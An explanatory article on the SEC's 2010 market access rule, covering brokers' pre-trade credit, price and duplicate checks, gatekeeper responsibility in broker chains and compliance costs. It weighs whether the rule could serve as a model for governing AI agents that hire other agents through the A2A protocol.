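# The SEC's market access rule as a model for governing AI agents that hire other agents

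## What is sponsored market access, and why compare it with AI agents that hire other agents?

Sponsored market access is an arrangement in US securities trading in which a broker lets a client send orders to a stock exchange in the broker's name without passing them through the broker's own trading systems. The practice grew with automated trading, and by 2010 some brokers were offering it without checking the orders at all. In November of that year, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule". It requires brokers to run automated checks on every order before it reaches an exchange.

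AI agents, software that uses a language model to plan and carry out jobs, can now pass work to one another in a roughly similar way. During a job, one company's agent can find another company's agent, send it a task and take back the result without a person arranging the handover. The agent that finally acts may be several steps away from whoever wanted the job done. The market access rule is a possible model for governing such agents because it dealt with an earlier case of machines acting in somebody else's name.

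### How an order reaches an exchange

An exchange matches buyers and sellers of shares and other securities. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity of a security, often with a limit on the price. Only registered broker-dealers may be members of an exchange, as the SEC (2010) noted when it proposed the rule in January, so even a hedge fund with billions to invest cannot send orders as a member. (A broker trades for clients and a dealer trades for itself. Many firms do both, and they are commonly called "brokers" for short.) Alternative trading systems, which match orders outside the exchanges, do admit other subscribers, though most of their users are brokers.

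Everyone else must therefore use a broker's access to trade. A code called the market participant identifier, or MPID, marks whose access an order uses. A broker is legally responsible for all trading under its MPID. In the release that adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) stressed that this holds whether the broker trades for itself, handles a client's order in the traditional way, or lets the client use the code electronically.

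In traditional brokerage, the client tells the broker what it wants and the broker enters the order. By 2010, large institutions had their own tools for placing orders, and brokers played little or no part in the trade. These institutions reached the exchange in two ways. Under direct market access, the client's program creates the order and sends it through the broker's systems, where the broker can inspect and stop it. Under sponsored access, the order carries the broker's MPID but reaches the exchange without passing through the broker's systems, sometimes over an outside technology firm's equipment.

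A sponsored order could still pass through a filter that was able to reject it before it reached the market. The industry called sponsored access without any such filter "naked" or "unfiltered" access.

The exchanges' own rules let non-members connect as "sponsored participants" if a member broker took responsibility for their trading and the parties made certain contractual commitments. Nasdaq went further in January 2010 by requiring brokers to set up controls for the clients they sponsored. The SEC called that a step in the right direction but wanted one standard for all venues, partly to keep trading from moving to the exchange with the least demanding rules.

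### What clients gained and what the SEC feared

Sponsored access appealed to clients partly because it was faster. Computers were already routing orders in milliseconds or even microseconds, and sending them through the broker's systems added delay. A fund that had spent heavily on a trading strategy could also avoid showing its orders to a broker before they reached the market. Clients saved on commissions, exchange fees and running costs, and brokers and exchanges could compete for more business. The SEC acknowledged all of these benefits, and its rule left clients free to trade electronically under a broker's name.

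The SEC was worried because brokers were responsible for their sponsored clients' trading. A broker that applied no checks "could be unaware of the trading activity occurring under its market identifier", the SEC wrote, and would have no way to control it. Some brokers simply took the client's word that it had suitable controls.

The release gives an example of what could follow. Suppose a faulty algorithm repeatedly sends the same order, at 1,000 orders per second, and nobody notices for two minutes. It would send 120,000 orders. If the average order is for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000, the total is $720 million. Two minutes is quick for a person who has to notice the problem, work out whose orders they are and find how to stop them, but an automated test that runs before each order is sent doesn't depend on human reaction time.

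The $720 million was hypothetical. The SEC's proposal also listed real incidents, and they are a mixed bag as evidence about sponsored access:

- In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen and instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at one yen. Exchange rules did not allow anyone to cancel the resulting trade.
- In September 2008 a flood of erroneous orders from a single market participant sent Google's share price down 93% at one point, and Nasdaq had to cancel numerous trades.
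- In September 2009 Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker, trading through it, had far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but Southwest could not respond in time and the trading went on until the close.

The Mizuho error was a human typing mistake. It supports the case for checking prices before an order goes out, but has little to do with clients' algorithms. Southwest comes closest to what the SEC feared, because one firm traded, another bore the loss, and warnings that arrived after the orders did not help. On May 6, 2010, between the proposal and the final rule, prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. The SEC cited this "flash crash" to show how fast trouble could spread through connected markets, but did not blame sponsored access for it.

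The SEC received 47 comment letters, nearly all supporting the rule's general aim, and adopted the rule with narrow changes on November 3, 2010, according to *A Return to Modesty*, a client summary by the law firm WilmerHale. Brokers had to comply by July 14, 2011. The rule ended naked access by requiring that the checks run before an order reaches the exchange and, with limited exceptions, that they be under the broker's own control. Sponsored access that met these requirements could continue.

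The duty also applies when a broker trades for itself. In the rule's best-known case, which was also the first enforcement action, Knight Capital was using its own access when it suffered its loss in 2012. The rule was already in force, and no sponsored client was involved.

### Agents, tools and other agents

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent can also plan a job and use software tools to carry it out, for example by searching a database, changing a file or buying something. Connecting each agent to each tool used to take custom programming, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting an agent to its own tools. As Jones and Blount (2026) describe it in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, a server offers tools, each with a described input and output, and the application that runs the agent controls the connection and the security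 boundary around it.

Agents hand work to each other through a different standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google launched it in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. In August, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that already managed MCP.

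An A2A exchange begins when the agent offering its services, the "remote agent", publishes an Agent Card. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the card as a structured file covering the agent's identity, capabilities, skills, network address and login requirements. The card sits at a standard location on the agent's own website, where other software can look for it. An organization may also keep a catalog of cards or give its agents a fixed list, but there is no single global register.

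The remote agent's operator writes the card, which limits what a client can learn from it. Ghumare's guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), notes that other agents read the listed skills when deciding where to send work, and advises that the examples there are "closer to product copy than to documentation". Version 1.0 lets operators sign their cards cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the operator signed it, which helps against forgery, but an operator can sign an exaggerated description as easily as an accurate one.

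After choosing a remote agent, the client agent sends it a message, which may be plain language, a file or structured data. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task with its own ID. The client can then follow the task through states such as "working", "input required", "completed" and "failed". In one of the specification's examples, the client sends a request to book a flight, with no other details. The remote agent marks the task "input required" and asks for the cities, and the client replies that the trip is from San Francisco to New York. When a task is finished, the client receives an "artifact", the protocol's term for a result such as a document or a dataset. The client can ask for a running task to be stopped, but the protocol does not guarantee that the task will stop.

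The client never sees how the remote agent does the work. The specification treats agents as potentially "opaque", meaning that they cooperate without access to one another's internal state, memory or tools. Ghumare adds that the underlying model and the plan are also hidden. Companies have ordinary reasons to want this, much as the trading funds did, because a supplier can offer an agent's services without opening its systems to every customer. But the client in the flight example could not tell from the protocol which booking service the remote agent had used, or whether it had passed the job to a third agent.

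Jones and Blount give a fuller example, in which a restaurant manager's agent urgently needs an ingredient. The agent reads the restaurant's stock records through MCP, asks several suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times through A2A, and chooses one. The chosen agent may offer a substitute if the ingredient has run out. This is runtime subcontracting, in which an agent chooses another agent to do part of a job while the job is running, with no contract agreed beforehand. If the supplier's agent turns to a wholesaler's agent in the same way, the job has passed along a delegation chain, and the restaurant may know only about the supplier's agent.

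It is hard to judge how much of this already happens. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes agents that read cards and delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff". Both bodies have an interest in the protocol's success, and the number of organizations that support it doesn't show how much it is used. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the most detail on Huawei's deployment, in which the phone maker's assistant hands tasks to agents inside apps on Huawei's own platform, which is quite different from hiring an unknown agent. The restaurant is an imagined case, as is Ghumare's planning agent, which sends a route request to a vendor's agent "it has never met". The technical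 means for open-ended subcontracting exist, but the public evidence of its use is weaker than the adoption figures suggest.

### The comparison

In both settings, a machine acts under someone else's name faster than a person can review what it does. A sponsored client's algorithm traded under the broker's MPID, and the A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* defines an A2A client as one that "acts on behalf of the user". A broker that ran no checks relied on the client's assurances, and an agent that hires an opaque agent relies largely on a card written by the other side. Orders move in microseconds, while an agent's task may take five seconds or twenty minutes, so a person could in principle approve each handover, and A2A lets a task pause for human input or authorization. But a job that splits into dozens of tasks across several companies would need dozens of approvals, many from people who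 cannot see the whole job, and much of the reason for using agents is to spare people that work.

The SEC required an automated check at the point of market access and made one identifiable firm responsible for it. Could a similar mandatory check work for AI agents that hire other agents? Two features of the stock market made the rule easier to write. Exchanges admit only registered brokers as members, so the SEC knew which firms to bind, whereas anyone with a website can publish an Agent Card. An order also has a price and a quantity that software can compare with a limit, while a delegated task may be only a sentence asking for a flight.

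## What must a broker check before an order reaches the exchange?

The text of Rule 15c3-5, as the SEC adopted it, fills little more than a page of the *Federal Register* and sets no specific dollar limits. Paragraph (b) requires a broker with market access to "establish, document, and maintain" a system of controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access, and to keep a written description of the system. Paragraph (c) lists what the system must include. Paragraph (d) puts the system under the broker's own control, with limited exceptions, and paragraph (e) requires the broker to review it.

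The duty covers every order that a broker sends to an exchange or alternative trading system, including orders that a person types in. According to the SEC staff's non-binding *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), it also covers the quotes of market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell the same securities. A broker may run the checks by hand only if people handle the order by hand from start to finish. The staff's example is a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person. If two people agree on a trade on the exchange floor and then enter it into a trading system, the automated checks apply when they enter it.

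The one partial exemption covers brokers that exchanges use to forward orders to another exchange showing a better price, as other SEC rules require. These orders have just been through a broker's checks, so the SEC excused the forwarding broker from repeating most of them. The forwarding broker must still screen for erroneous and duplicate orders.

The rule took effect on January 14, 2011, and most of it applied to brokers from July 14. In June, the SEC gave brokers until November 30 to set credit and capital thresholds and to apply any part of the rule to bonds and other fixed-income securities, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. Three industry groups had told the agency that many brokers did not yet have such thresholds and that bond traders had generally not used pre-trade checks.

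### The financial checks

Paragraph (c)(1) is meant to limit how much money a broker can lose through its market access. The broker must set limits in advance on each client's exposure and on the total exposure it will carry, and must reject any order that would exceed either limit. SEC staff use "credit" for the limit on a client and "capital" for the limit on the broker's own trading, so a capital threshold applied to Knight. Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower limits, for example on a single security or industry.

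A limit on total value doesn't catch every mistake. The SEC gives the example of a person who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit threshold would treat them alike. It would also have treated Mizuho's mistaken order of 2005 like the intended one, because Mizuho swapped the price and the quantity. To catch such mistakes, the software has to compare the order's price with the security's current market price.

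The rule requires brokers to reject orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters". They can apply these limits to each order separately or to all the orders that arrive over a short period. Checking orders together matters when a faulty program sends thousands of small orders, because each one may look normal.

Brokers must also block orders that appear to be duplicates, which is hard because a trader may really want to buy 300 shares at $20 twice in a row. The company that ran the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to drop or clarify this requirement, and SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, warned that brokers would reject orders that were not duplicates. The SEC kept the requirement and told brokers to take account of the type of client, its trading patterns and its past orders. It added that a duplicate check for a high-frequency trader might well be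 more tolerant than one for individual investors. That makes sense in ordinary trading, but it means the clients whose programs can repeat a mistake fastest may get the loosest check.

### The regulatory checks

Paragraph (c)(2) covers compliance with the law and the exchanges' rules. Several commenters feared that it would give brokers new responsibilities, and the SEC replied that it was not adding to their existing duties. Brokers already had to follow these rules, but they now also needed a mechanism that could enforce them at the speed of automated trading.

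Three of the duties in this paragraph apply before the order goes out:

- The broker must block an order unless it meets every requirement that has to be met before entry. An order must not breach a trading halt, for instance, or the exchange's rules on special types of order. If the client is selling borrowed shares (a "short sale"), the order must be marked as such and somebody must first have located shares to borrow.
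- The broker must block orders in securities that it or the client may not trade. A broker that is not qualified to trade options has to stop options orders automatically, whether they are its own or a client's.
- Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the systems that reach the market. The SEC expected brokers to vet these users, keep the equipment physically secure and verify identities.

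The paragraph's remaining duty, to send reports of executed trades to surveillance staff, applies afterwards.

### One order, step by step

The rule does not prescribe an order for the checks or a formula for exposure. A simple program that applied it to one incoming order could work like this:

1. Confirm that the order comes from an approved person or account. If not, reject it.
2. Look up whether the client or the broker is barred from trading this security. If so, reject it.
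3. Test the order against the legal and exchange requirements that apply before entry, such as trading halts. If it fails any of them, reject it.
4. Compare the price with the current quoted price, and the size with the maximum set for this client. If either is out of range, reject the order.
5. Compare the order with the client's other recent orders. If it looks like a duplicate, or if the recent orders together exceed a set limit, reject it.
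6. Calculate the exposure that the client, and the broker as a whole, would have if the order went through. If either figure is above its threshold, reject the order.
7. Send the order to the exchange and add it to the client's open orders.

An open order has reached the market but has not yet traded. When it trades, the program moves its value from the open total to the executed total. If the client cancels it, the program subtracts its value from the open total.

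Each check compares the order with data the broker already has or can look up immediately, such as a list of accounts, a market price or a running total. No check depends on why the client wants to trade. Before the order arrives, people do the difficult work of choosing the limits and keeping the data accurate.

### Why open orders count toward the limit

For step 6, the broker has to decide what counts as exposure. Suppose a client has a credit threshold of $1,000,000. It has already bought $500,000 of shares today and has open orders to buy another $600,000. It now sends an order for $150,000. (All the orders are purchases, so nothing offsets anything else.)

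If the open orders count in full, the exposure would be $500,000 + $600,000 + $150,000 = $1,250,000, and the program rejects the new order. If the broker has a model that expects half of the open orders to trade, they count for only $300,000. The total is then $950,000 and the order passes. In general, the order passes if

executed trades + (*f* × open orders) + new order ≤ threshold,

where *f* is the share of open orders that the broker expects to trade. In this example, the result changes when *f* is about 58%.

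The investment bank Goldman Sachs proposed that a broker count only executed trades toward the limit, and block new orders and cancel open ones once those trades had passed it. The SEC refused because a client can build up exposure very quickly by entering orders, and a check based on executed trades happens only after the client has taken on that exposure. An open order is a commitment that someone else in the market can accept at any moment, and the broker may not be able to cancel it in time.

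In the SEC's $720 million example, a runaway algorithm sends 1,000 orders of $6,000 each per second. With a threshold of $1,000,000 and open orders counted in full, the broker's program would let through 166 orders, worth $996,000, and reject the next one after about a sixth of a second. If the broker counted only executed trades, the algorithm could keep sending orders until the market had filled $1,000,000 of them, and all the rest would still be open.

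However, some trading strategies involve entering many orders and canceling most of them, and the SEC accepted that counting every open order in full would "significantly overestimate" the exposure in some of these cases. A market maker might have to stop quoting while it was still far from its real limit. The final release therefore allows brokers to discount open orders, using "reasonable risk management models" to estimate how likely they are to trade. A broker that does this should keep checking the model's accuracy and correct its calculations where needed. The SEC also suggested early warnings for when a client gets close to its threshold.

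A discount makes the check less effective against the sort of failure in the SEC's example. If the model estimates that only 5% of open orders will trade, which might be realistic for a very active strategy, the same $1,000,000 threshold would let the runaway algorithm enter 3,314 orders worth almost $20 million in a little over three seconds, provided that none had traded yet. Once the orders began to trade, they would count in full and the check would start rejecting new ones, but the open orders would already be in the market. The model's estimate comes from normal trading, so it is unreliable when an algorithm malfunctions. A broker that uses a large discount therefore depends more on its size and duplicate checks, which do not use the estimate.

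### Dividing a limit among exchanges

A client may trade on several exchanges at once, and a separate check at each one would not cover the client's orders on the others. BIDS Trading, which ran an alternative trading system, asked whether brokers could set limits market by market. The SEC said they could, provided the separate limits added up to no more than the client's overall limit. For example, a broker that limits a client to $1,000,000 across five exchanges could allow $200,000 on each.

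The broker may not then raise the limit on one exchange because the client has not used its allowance on another. It must set each check as if the client had already reached its limit on every other exchange. This keeps the total within $1,000,000 even if the five checks share no information, but it wastes capacity. A client that has not traded all day could not place a $300,000 order on one exchange, although the order is well within its overall limit.

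The alternative is a shared running total, which lets the client use the whole limit wherever it likes but requires the systems running the checks to stay connected. SEC staff later confirmed that a broker using several stand-alone systems must coordinate them so that together they comply with the rule.

### Why the SEC set no numerical limits

The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, but lets each broker set the numbers. The SEC explained that a broker serving only individual investors might need quite different controls from one serving high-frequency traders. A single dollar limit would have been far too high for most individuals or far too low for a large fund. The American Bar Association's securities committee had also asked the SEC to clarify that it would not impose a uniform test that unreasonably burdened smaller brokers.

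The SEC expected a broker to examine each client's business, finances and trading patterns before setting a credit threshold, to record its decision, and to adjust the threshold when circumstances changed. SEC staff described the choice as a matter of "reasonable business judgment", but said the broker should be ready to show why it chose a particular figure and how that figure "meaningfully limits" its exposure. A $1 billion threshold for a client that normally trades $1 million a day would be a pre-set limit, but the broker would have difficulty showing that it meaningfully limits exposure.

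This flexibility means brokers may not find out whether a regulator agrees with their judgment until an examination or a loss. Deutsche Bank raised this concern about the narrower limits for particular securities or industries. It called the requirement vague and worried that the SEC could find a broker in violation for failing to set them. The SEC kept the wording and answered that it was meant to give brokers flexibility, but a broker still has to guess when narrower limits are "appropriate".

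The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry body that examines US brokers. Its *Market Access Rule* gives examples of what its examiners consider inadequate, including firms that could not show that their thresholds were reasonable and firms with poor procedures for changing thresholds during the day. If a client needs extra room for one large trade, the broker may raise its limit, but someone should approve and document the increase and make sure that the limit goes back down afterwards. Otherwise a threshold that was sensible at first can gradually become too high to limit anything.

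### What happens after the trade

Under paragraph (c)(2)(iv), the broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. The SEC expected brokers to be able to identify the client behind each report. The reports give staff a more definite figure for the broker's exposure than an estimate based on open orders, and help them investigate or halt suspicious trading.

The investigation does not have to be immediate, but surveillance for fraud and manipulation should take place "in a timely fashion", depending on the circumstances. This division is sensible because manipulation often consists of a pattern that is not visible in any single order. In a wash sale, a trader is effectively on both sides of the same trade, which creates a false impression of activity. In "marking the close", a trader places orders near the end of the day to influence the closing price. Each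 order in these schemes may have a normal price and size, come from an approved account and fall well within the client's credit limit.

Some misconduct also depends on what the trader intended. SIFMA asked the SEC to make clear that the rule would not make brokers liable for their clients' violations of that kind. The SEC answered that the rule neither expanded nor reduced brokers' existing obligations, so they still had to watch for manipulation but did not have to detect it before sending an order.

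Investment funds worried instead that the reports would reveal their trading to the broker. The SEC replied that only the appropriate surveillance staff needed to receive the reports, and that it expected brokers to keep the information confidential. A fund that had used sponsored access partly to hide its strategy still had to let some of the broker's staff see its trades.

### The yearly review and the chief executive's certificate

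Paragraph (e) requires a broker to review regularly whether its controls work and to deal promptly with any problems. At least once a year, it must review its market access business as a whole, following written procedures, and document the result. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must certify each year that the controls comply with paragraphs (b) and (c) and that the review took place. The broker keeps the certificate in its records, where examiners can inspect it.

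Eleven comment letters discussed these requirements. Some commenters called them costly and said they would take supervisors away from other work. The trading firm EWT suggested that another officer or an outside firm sign instead. Others pointed out that a FINRA rule already required chief executives to certify their firms' supervisory systems each year. The SEC allowed brokers to put both certifications in one document but required a separate statement about market access and the chief executive's signature. It wanted the most senior managers to be responsible for the controls, and hoped the requirement would make business and compliance staff talk to each other.

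One broker, Lek Securities, objected that chief executives are unlikely to be specialists in computerized risk controls and would have to hire consultants. The SEC answered that compliance staff would do most of the work and the chief executive would review it. The value of the chief executive's signature therefore depends on how well the controls were tested. FINRA's list of good practices that its examiners have seen includes basing the certificate on periodic testing of the controls.

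### Cost and delay

The SEC estimated that the rule would apply to 1,375 brokers and cost them about $114 million to introduce and $113 million a year after that.

| Estimated cost | Average per broker | All 1,375 brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, initial | $51,000 | $70.1 million |
| Legal and compliance, initial | $32,200 | $44.3 million |
| **Total, initial** | **$83,200** | **$114.4 million** |
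| Technology, each year | $47,300 | $65.0 million |
| Legal and compliance, each year | $34,800 | $47.9 million |
| **Total, each year** | **$82,100** | **$112.9 million** |

The chief executive's five hours of work account for more than half of the yearly legal and compliance cost. The SEC valued that time at $4,055 an hour, based on the pay of chief executives at large banks.

The averages combine two very different groups of firms. The SEC assumed that 95% of brokers already had a suitable system and would need about two weeks to upgrade it, at a technology cost of roughly $39,500. It assumed the other 5% would spend three months building one, at about $270,000.

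Several brokers thought these figures were much too low. Pershing estimated that building or buying the technology would cost between $500,000 and $1 million a year, and Wedbush Securities estimated more than $2 million. Lek expected compliance to cost 10 to 20 times the SEC's estimate. It said the market data alone would cost more than that estimate, because a broker would have to process prices for hundreds of thousands of securities.

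The SEC left its technology estimates per broker unchanged. It accepted that some firms would pay as much as the commenters said, but expected far more firms to pay very little, since most were already "close to full compliance". The brokers had an interest in giving high figures, and an average can be right even if a few firms pay many times more. But the SEC's confidence looks less justified because seven months later it granted an extension, after industry groups reported that many brokers had no suitable credit and capital controls. The estimate was most likely too low for those firms, though the groups did not give a number.

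The SEC did not estimate how long the checks would delay each order, but it recognized that slower orders could reduce trading, make it harder to find a buyer or seller, and raise costs. It also put no dollar value on the benefits, arguing instead that preventing unfiltered, or "naked", access and protecting investors justified the costs. It was unclear how much trading the ban on naked access would affect. The SEC cited a research firm's estimate that such access accounted for 38% of daily US share trading, while Lime Brokerage, which supported pre-trade checks, gave a range of 10% to 38%.

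Smaller firms expected to suffer most. Jane Street, a trading firm, argued that small brokers used sponsored access to compete with larger ones, because they could not afford their own fast connections and got lower exchange fees by combining their orders with other firms'. The American Bar Association's committee said the added delay would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless. The SEC conceded the rule might drive smaller brokers to merge and might make trading more expensive for consumers, but thought protecting the market was worth it.

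Wedbush saw an advantage in applying certain checks to every order, whether sponsored or not. If some clients can avoid a check, they gain speed over those who cannot, and brokers have a reason to offer unchecked access to keep clients. A universal requirement removes that reason. Orders can still differ in speed, because a broker can design its own checks while a client must go through its broker's. The bar association's committee predicted that some algorithmic trading firms would register as brokers to avoid the extra delay. Any firm that did so would have to run the checks itself.

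## Who must run the checks when an order passes through several firms?

An order often goes through more than one broker before it reaches an exchange. A small broker whose clients want to trade on an exchange it has not joined may send their orders through a larger broker that is a member. SIFMA described several such arrangements to the SEC in 2010. In one, the broker that deals with the clients (the "introducing broker") reaches the exchange through a second firm and uses a third to settle the trades.

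Any of these firms could check the order, but Rule 15c3-5 gives the duty to the broker whose market access the order uses, normally the last broker before the exchange. That broker is the gatekeeper, the firm that must run the checks and answer for whatever passes them. Paragraph (d) limits how much of this job the gatekeeper may leave to others.

### What "direct and exclusive control" means

Paragraph (d) puts the checks under the gatekeeper's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC wanted to stop brokers from relying on clients or technology suppliers to set up and maintain the checks, a practice that exchange rules still allowed in 2010.

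Control is direct if the gatekeeper's own staff can watch the checks working in real time, and exclusive if nobody else can decide to change them. If a client reaches its credit limit during the trading day, only the gatekeeper may decide whether to raise it.

The gatekeeper may pay an outside company to design, build and maintain the system, which may sit on that company's premises and run on machines the gatekeeper does not own. The company may also change a setting for the gatekeeper, but only when the gatekeeper specifically instructs it to each time. For example, a broker could tell the company to raise one client's limit to $2 million until the close of trading, but it could not leave a standing instruction to raise limits by 10% whenever a client asks, because the broker would no longer be making the decision.

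The SEC reasoned that the gatekeeper takes on the immediate financial risk of every order, and that its failure could harm other firms. The SEC considered this responsibility too great to leave to a third party, especially a client, which would in effect be "policing itself".

### Why the client may not supply the technology

A company that supplies the checking system must be independent of the client whose orders the system checks. It may not be the client's affiliate, meaning a company that controls the client, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. The SEC also said it would look at the substance of the relationship. A software firm with no ownership ties to a hedge fund could still fail to qualify as independent if, for example, the fund was its largest customer and this could affect how well it did the job.

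Several commenters objected. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, argued that a client's technology could work just as well. It also argued that brokers could have a conflict of interest too, since a broker that trades for itself could gain an advantage if its checks slowed its clients' orders. Lime Brokerage suggested letting a broker buy a client's system, show that the client could no longer control it, and use it to check that client's orders. Fortis, a bank that cleared trades, warned that delays from independent systems "could destroy the business model" of some arrangements for options traders.

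The SEC accepted that some clients had effective technology but barred brokers from relying on a system that the client had designed, built or maintained. That rules out Lime's proposal, even though the client would have given up control. The strict ban has a practical basis, because whoever designs a check knows what it will miss. Clients may still add stricter limits, as the brokerage group ConvergEx had requested. The SEC only partly addressed the funds' worry about brokers' own traders, because a broker's checks on its own orders may still be faster.

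The broker, as gatekeeper, may not take anyone's word that a system is suitable. Goldman Sachs asked whether a broker could accept a statement that a supplier was independent. Deutsche Bank asked whether it could trust an exchange's description of the exchange's own checking tools unless it learned of a problem. The SEC said no to both and required brokers to investigate for themselves, even when the supplier is a regulated exchange. A tool that suits one broker's clients may be a poor fit for another's, and each broker knows its own clients better than the exchange does. There is therefore a reason for hundreds of brokers to examine the same tool, even though it may seem wasteful.

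### The 2010 dispute over chains of brokers

The SEC's January 2010 proposal would have kept every check under the gatekeeper's control, even if the gatekeeper's client was itself a registered broker. Most commenters on this point wanted brokers to be able to divide the duties by contract.

Their main argument was that the introducing broker knows more about the clients. For example, a small broker, Birch, might send the orders of 40 clients through a larger one, Oak, which is a member of the exchange. Birch opened the clients' accounts and knows their finances and which shares they may not trade. Oak may see only one shared account in Birch's name. If the law made Oak alone responsible for spotting misconduct by one of the 40, Oak would have a duty it lacked the information to carry out.

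Commenters also pointed out that brokers could already divide duties. Rules of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and of FINRA's predecessor let an introducing broker and a clearing broker agree in writing who would approve accounts, extend credit and keep records. Penson, a clearing firm, added that a broker in Birch's position is itself regulated, so the authorities could identify its trading and take action against it.

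These commenters disagreed about how much responsibility should move with the work:

- Pershing, another clearing firm, thought the gatekeeper should be able to rely on the other broker unless there were "obvious red flags".
- Fortis argued that a firm can delegate the performance of a duty but not responsibility for it.
- ConvergEx thought the gatekeeper should have no duty to supervise another broker at all, because it would not know that broker's clients.
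- JPMorgan and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago wanted the SEC to specify which tasks brokers could hand over.

FINRA and NYSE wanted the gatekeeper to be fully responsible for all trading under its MPID, including trading by other brokers. NYSE argued that an exchange that finds a problem with an order has to hold a particular firm responsible. If responsibility depended on who the client was, the exchange would first have to find out whether the order came from a registered broker and whether that broker was also a member of the exchange. If the gatekeeper is always responsible, the exchange can identify the responsible firm from the MPID on the order. FINRA added that the client broker should keep its own legal duties, so Oak's responsibility would not excuse Birch.

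The two camps were closer than they seem. Birch could run some of the checks while Oak remained responsible for them, and the SEC also lists FINRA among those that urged it to let brokers allocate checks.

### What a gatekeeper may hand over

The final rule follows that compromise. The gatekeeper may give another firm control of a check only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The check is one of the regulatory checks in paragraph (c)(2).
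- The other firm is a registered broker and a client of the gatekeeper.
- The gatekeeper has a reasonable basis for concluding that the other broker has better access to the end client and its trading information, and can therefore run the check more effectively.
- A written contract specifies which checks the other broker will control.
- The gatekeeper investigates the other broker thoroughly beforehand and keeps reviewing its performance, ending the arrangement if necessary.

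For Oak and Birch, the conditions work out as follows.

| Check | May Oak give control to Birch? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and capital thresholds | No | They are financial checks |
| Price, size and duplicate orders | No | They are financial checks |
| Whether trades suit the client's finances and aims | Yes | Birch deals with the client directly |
| Securities the client may not trade | Yes | Birch is more likely to know the restrictions |
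| Surveillance for fraud and manipulation | Yes | Birch can see each client's account |

The SEC said its examples were not a complete list. But Oak would have trouble justifying a contract that made Birch check whether trading in a share has been halted, because Oak can find that out just as easily.

The exception is useful for surveillance. Suppose one person controls two accounts at Birch and sells 500 shares from one while buying 500 with the other. Oak sees a purchase and a sale in Birch's shared account, which could come from two unconnected clients. Birch can look up who controls the accounts and recognize a possible wash sale. If Oak assigns this surveillance to Birch, the SEC expects Oak to send Birch the reports of executed trades immediately.

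Oak remains responsible for the result. Birch's written promise that it has suitable controls is not enough, because the SEC was as concerned about empty assurances between brokers as about those from other clients. Oak must review for itself whether the controls work. Oak therefore saves less by handing over a check, but it also has a reason to choose its client brokers carefully.

Keeping the financial checks with Oak protects Oak from large losses but does less to catch a mistake by one of Birch's clients. Oak must set a credit threshold for Birch, its own client, but not for each of the 40 people behind Birch. If the threshold is $10 million and Birch's clients have used $2 million, a $5 million order would pass the credit check even if it came from someone who normally trades $50,000 a day. Oak's size check might stop the order, but a maximum that suits a whole brokerage may be too high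 for one of its clients. The SEC said a gatekeeper "may also wish" to get assurances that a client broker has set individual limits, but did not require it.

### One set of checks for each order

Several commenters, including three members of Congress, feared that the rule would make every broker in a chain run its own pre-trade checks. Some brokers said this could make the chains impractical for the firms that relied on them. The SEC replied that the rule applies to the broker with market access and does not require "multiple layers of pre-trade controls for any order".

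A firm can be responsible for checking some of its orders but not others. If Birch joins one exchange but still uses Oak to reach another, Birch must check the orders it sends to the first exchange under its own MPID, and Oak must check those that go to the second.

Requiring only one set of checks avoids repeated delays and makes it clear who is responsible, but it also means the rule does not guarantee a backup. If someone at Oak sets a limit wrongly, a faulty order from Birch's client can reach the market unless Birch or the exchange runs its own check.

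### Orders that an exchange forwards

An exchange may forward an order to another exchange, and the partial exemption for routing brokers applies at this step. Rule 611, part of the SEC's Regulation NMS, requires exchanges to have procedures to prevent trades at a worse price than another exchange is publicly quoting. Suppose Oak checks an order to buy 300 shares and sends it to an exchange where the lowest asking price is $20.05. A second exchange is quoting $20.00, so the first exchange uses a routing broker to forward the order there.

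The routing broker has its own market access, so the original proposal would have required it to repeat all the checks. Eight commenters objected to covering such firms, and some argued that a routing broker would not know enough about the client to run the checks properly.

The SEC agreed to the exemption, but only where the broker's sole purpose is to help the exchange comply with Rule 611 or the equivalent plan for options. If an exchange's customers use its routing broker for other services, such as "directed routing", in which a customer chooses where the order goes, the broker must run all the checks. The SEC explained that these services may involve "new decision-making by the routing broker".

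This distinction is sensible because Oak checked a particular order, and a firm that merely passes it on adds little risk. A firm that makes new decisions about the order may send something to the market that Oak had no chance to assess. Forwarding can still go wrong, because faulty software could change an order or send it twice, so the screening for erroneous and duplicate orders still applies.

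### Should exchanges run the checks instead?

Every order in a chain must reach a trading venue, so the venue is an obvious place to check it. Pershing, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and others argued that exchanges were best placed to catch erroneous orders and enforce their own rules on trading halts and special order types. A check at the exchange would also treat all orders there alike. Newedge, another broker, said exchange checks would spread the burden more fairly among those who benefit from trading. Some exchanges already offered their members tools for such checks.

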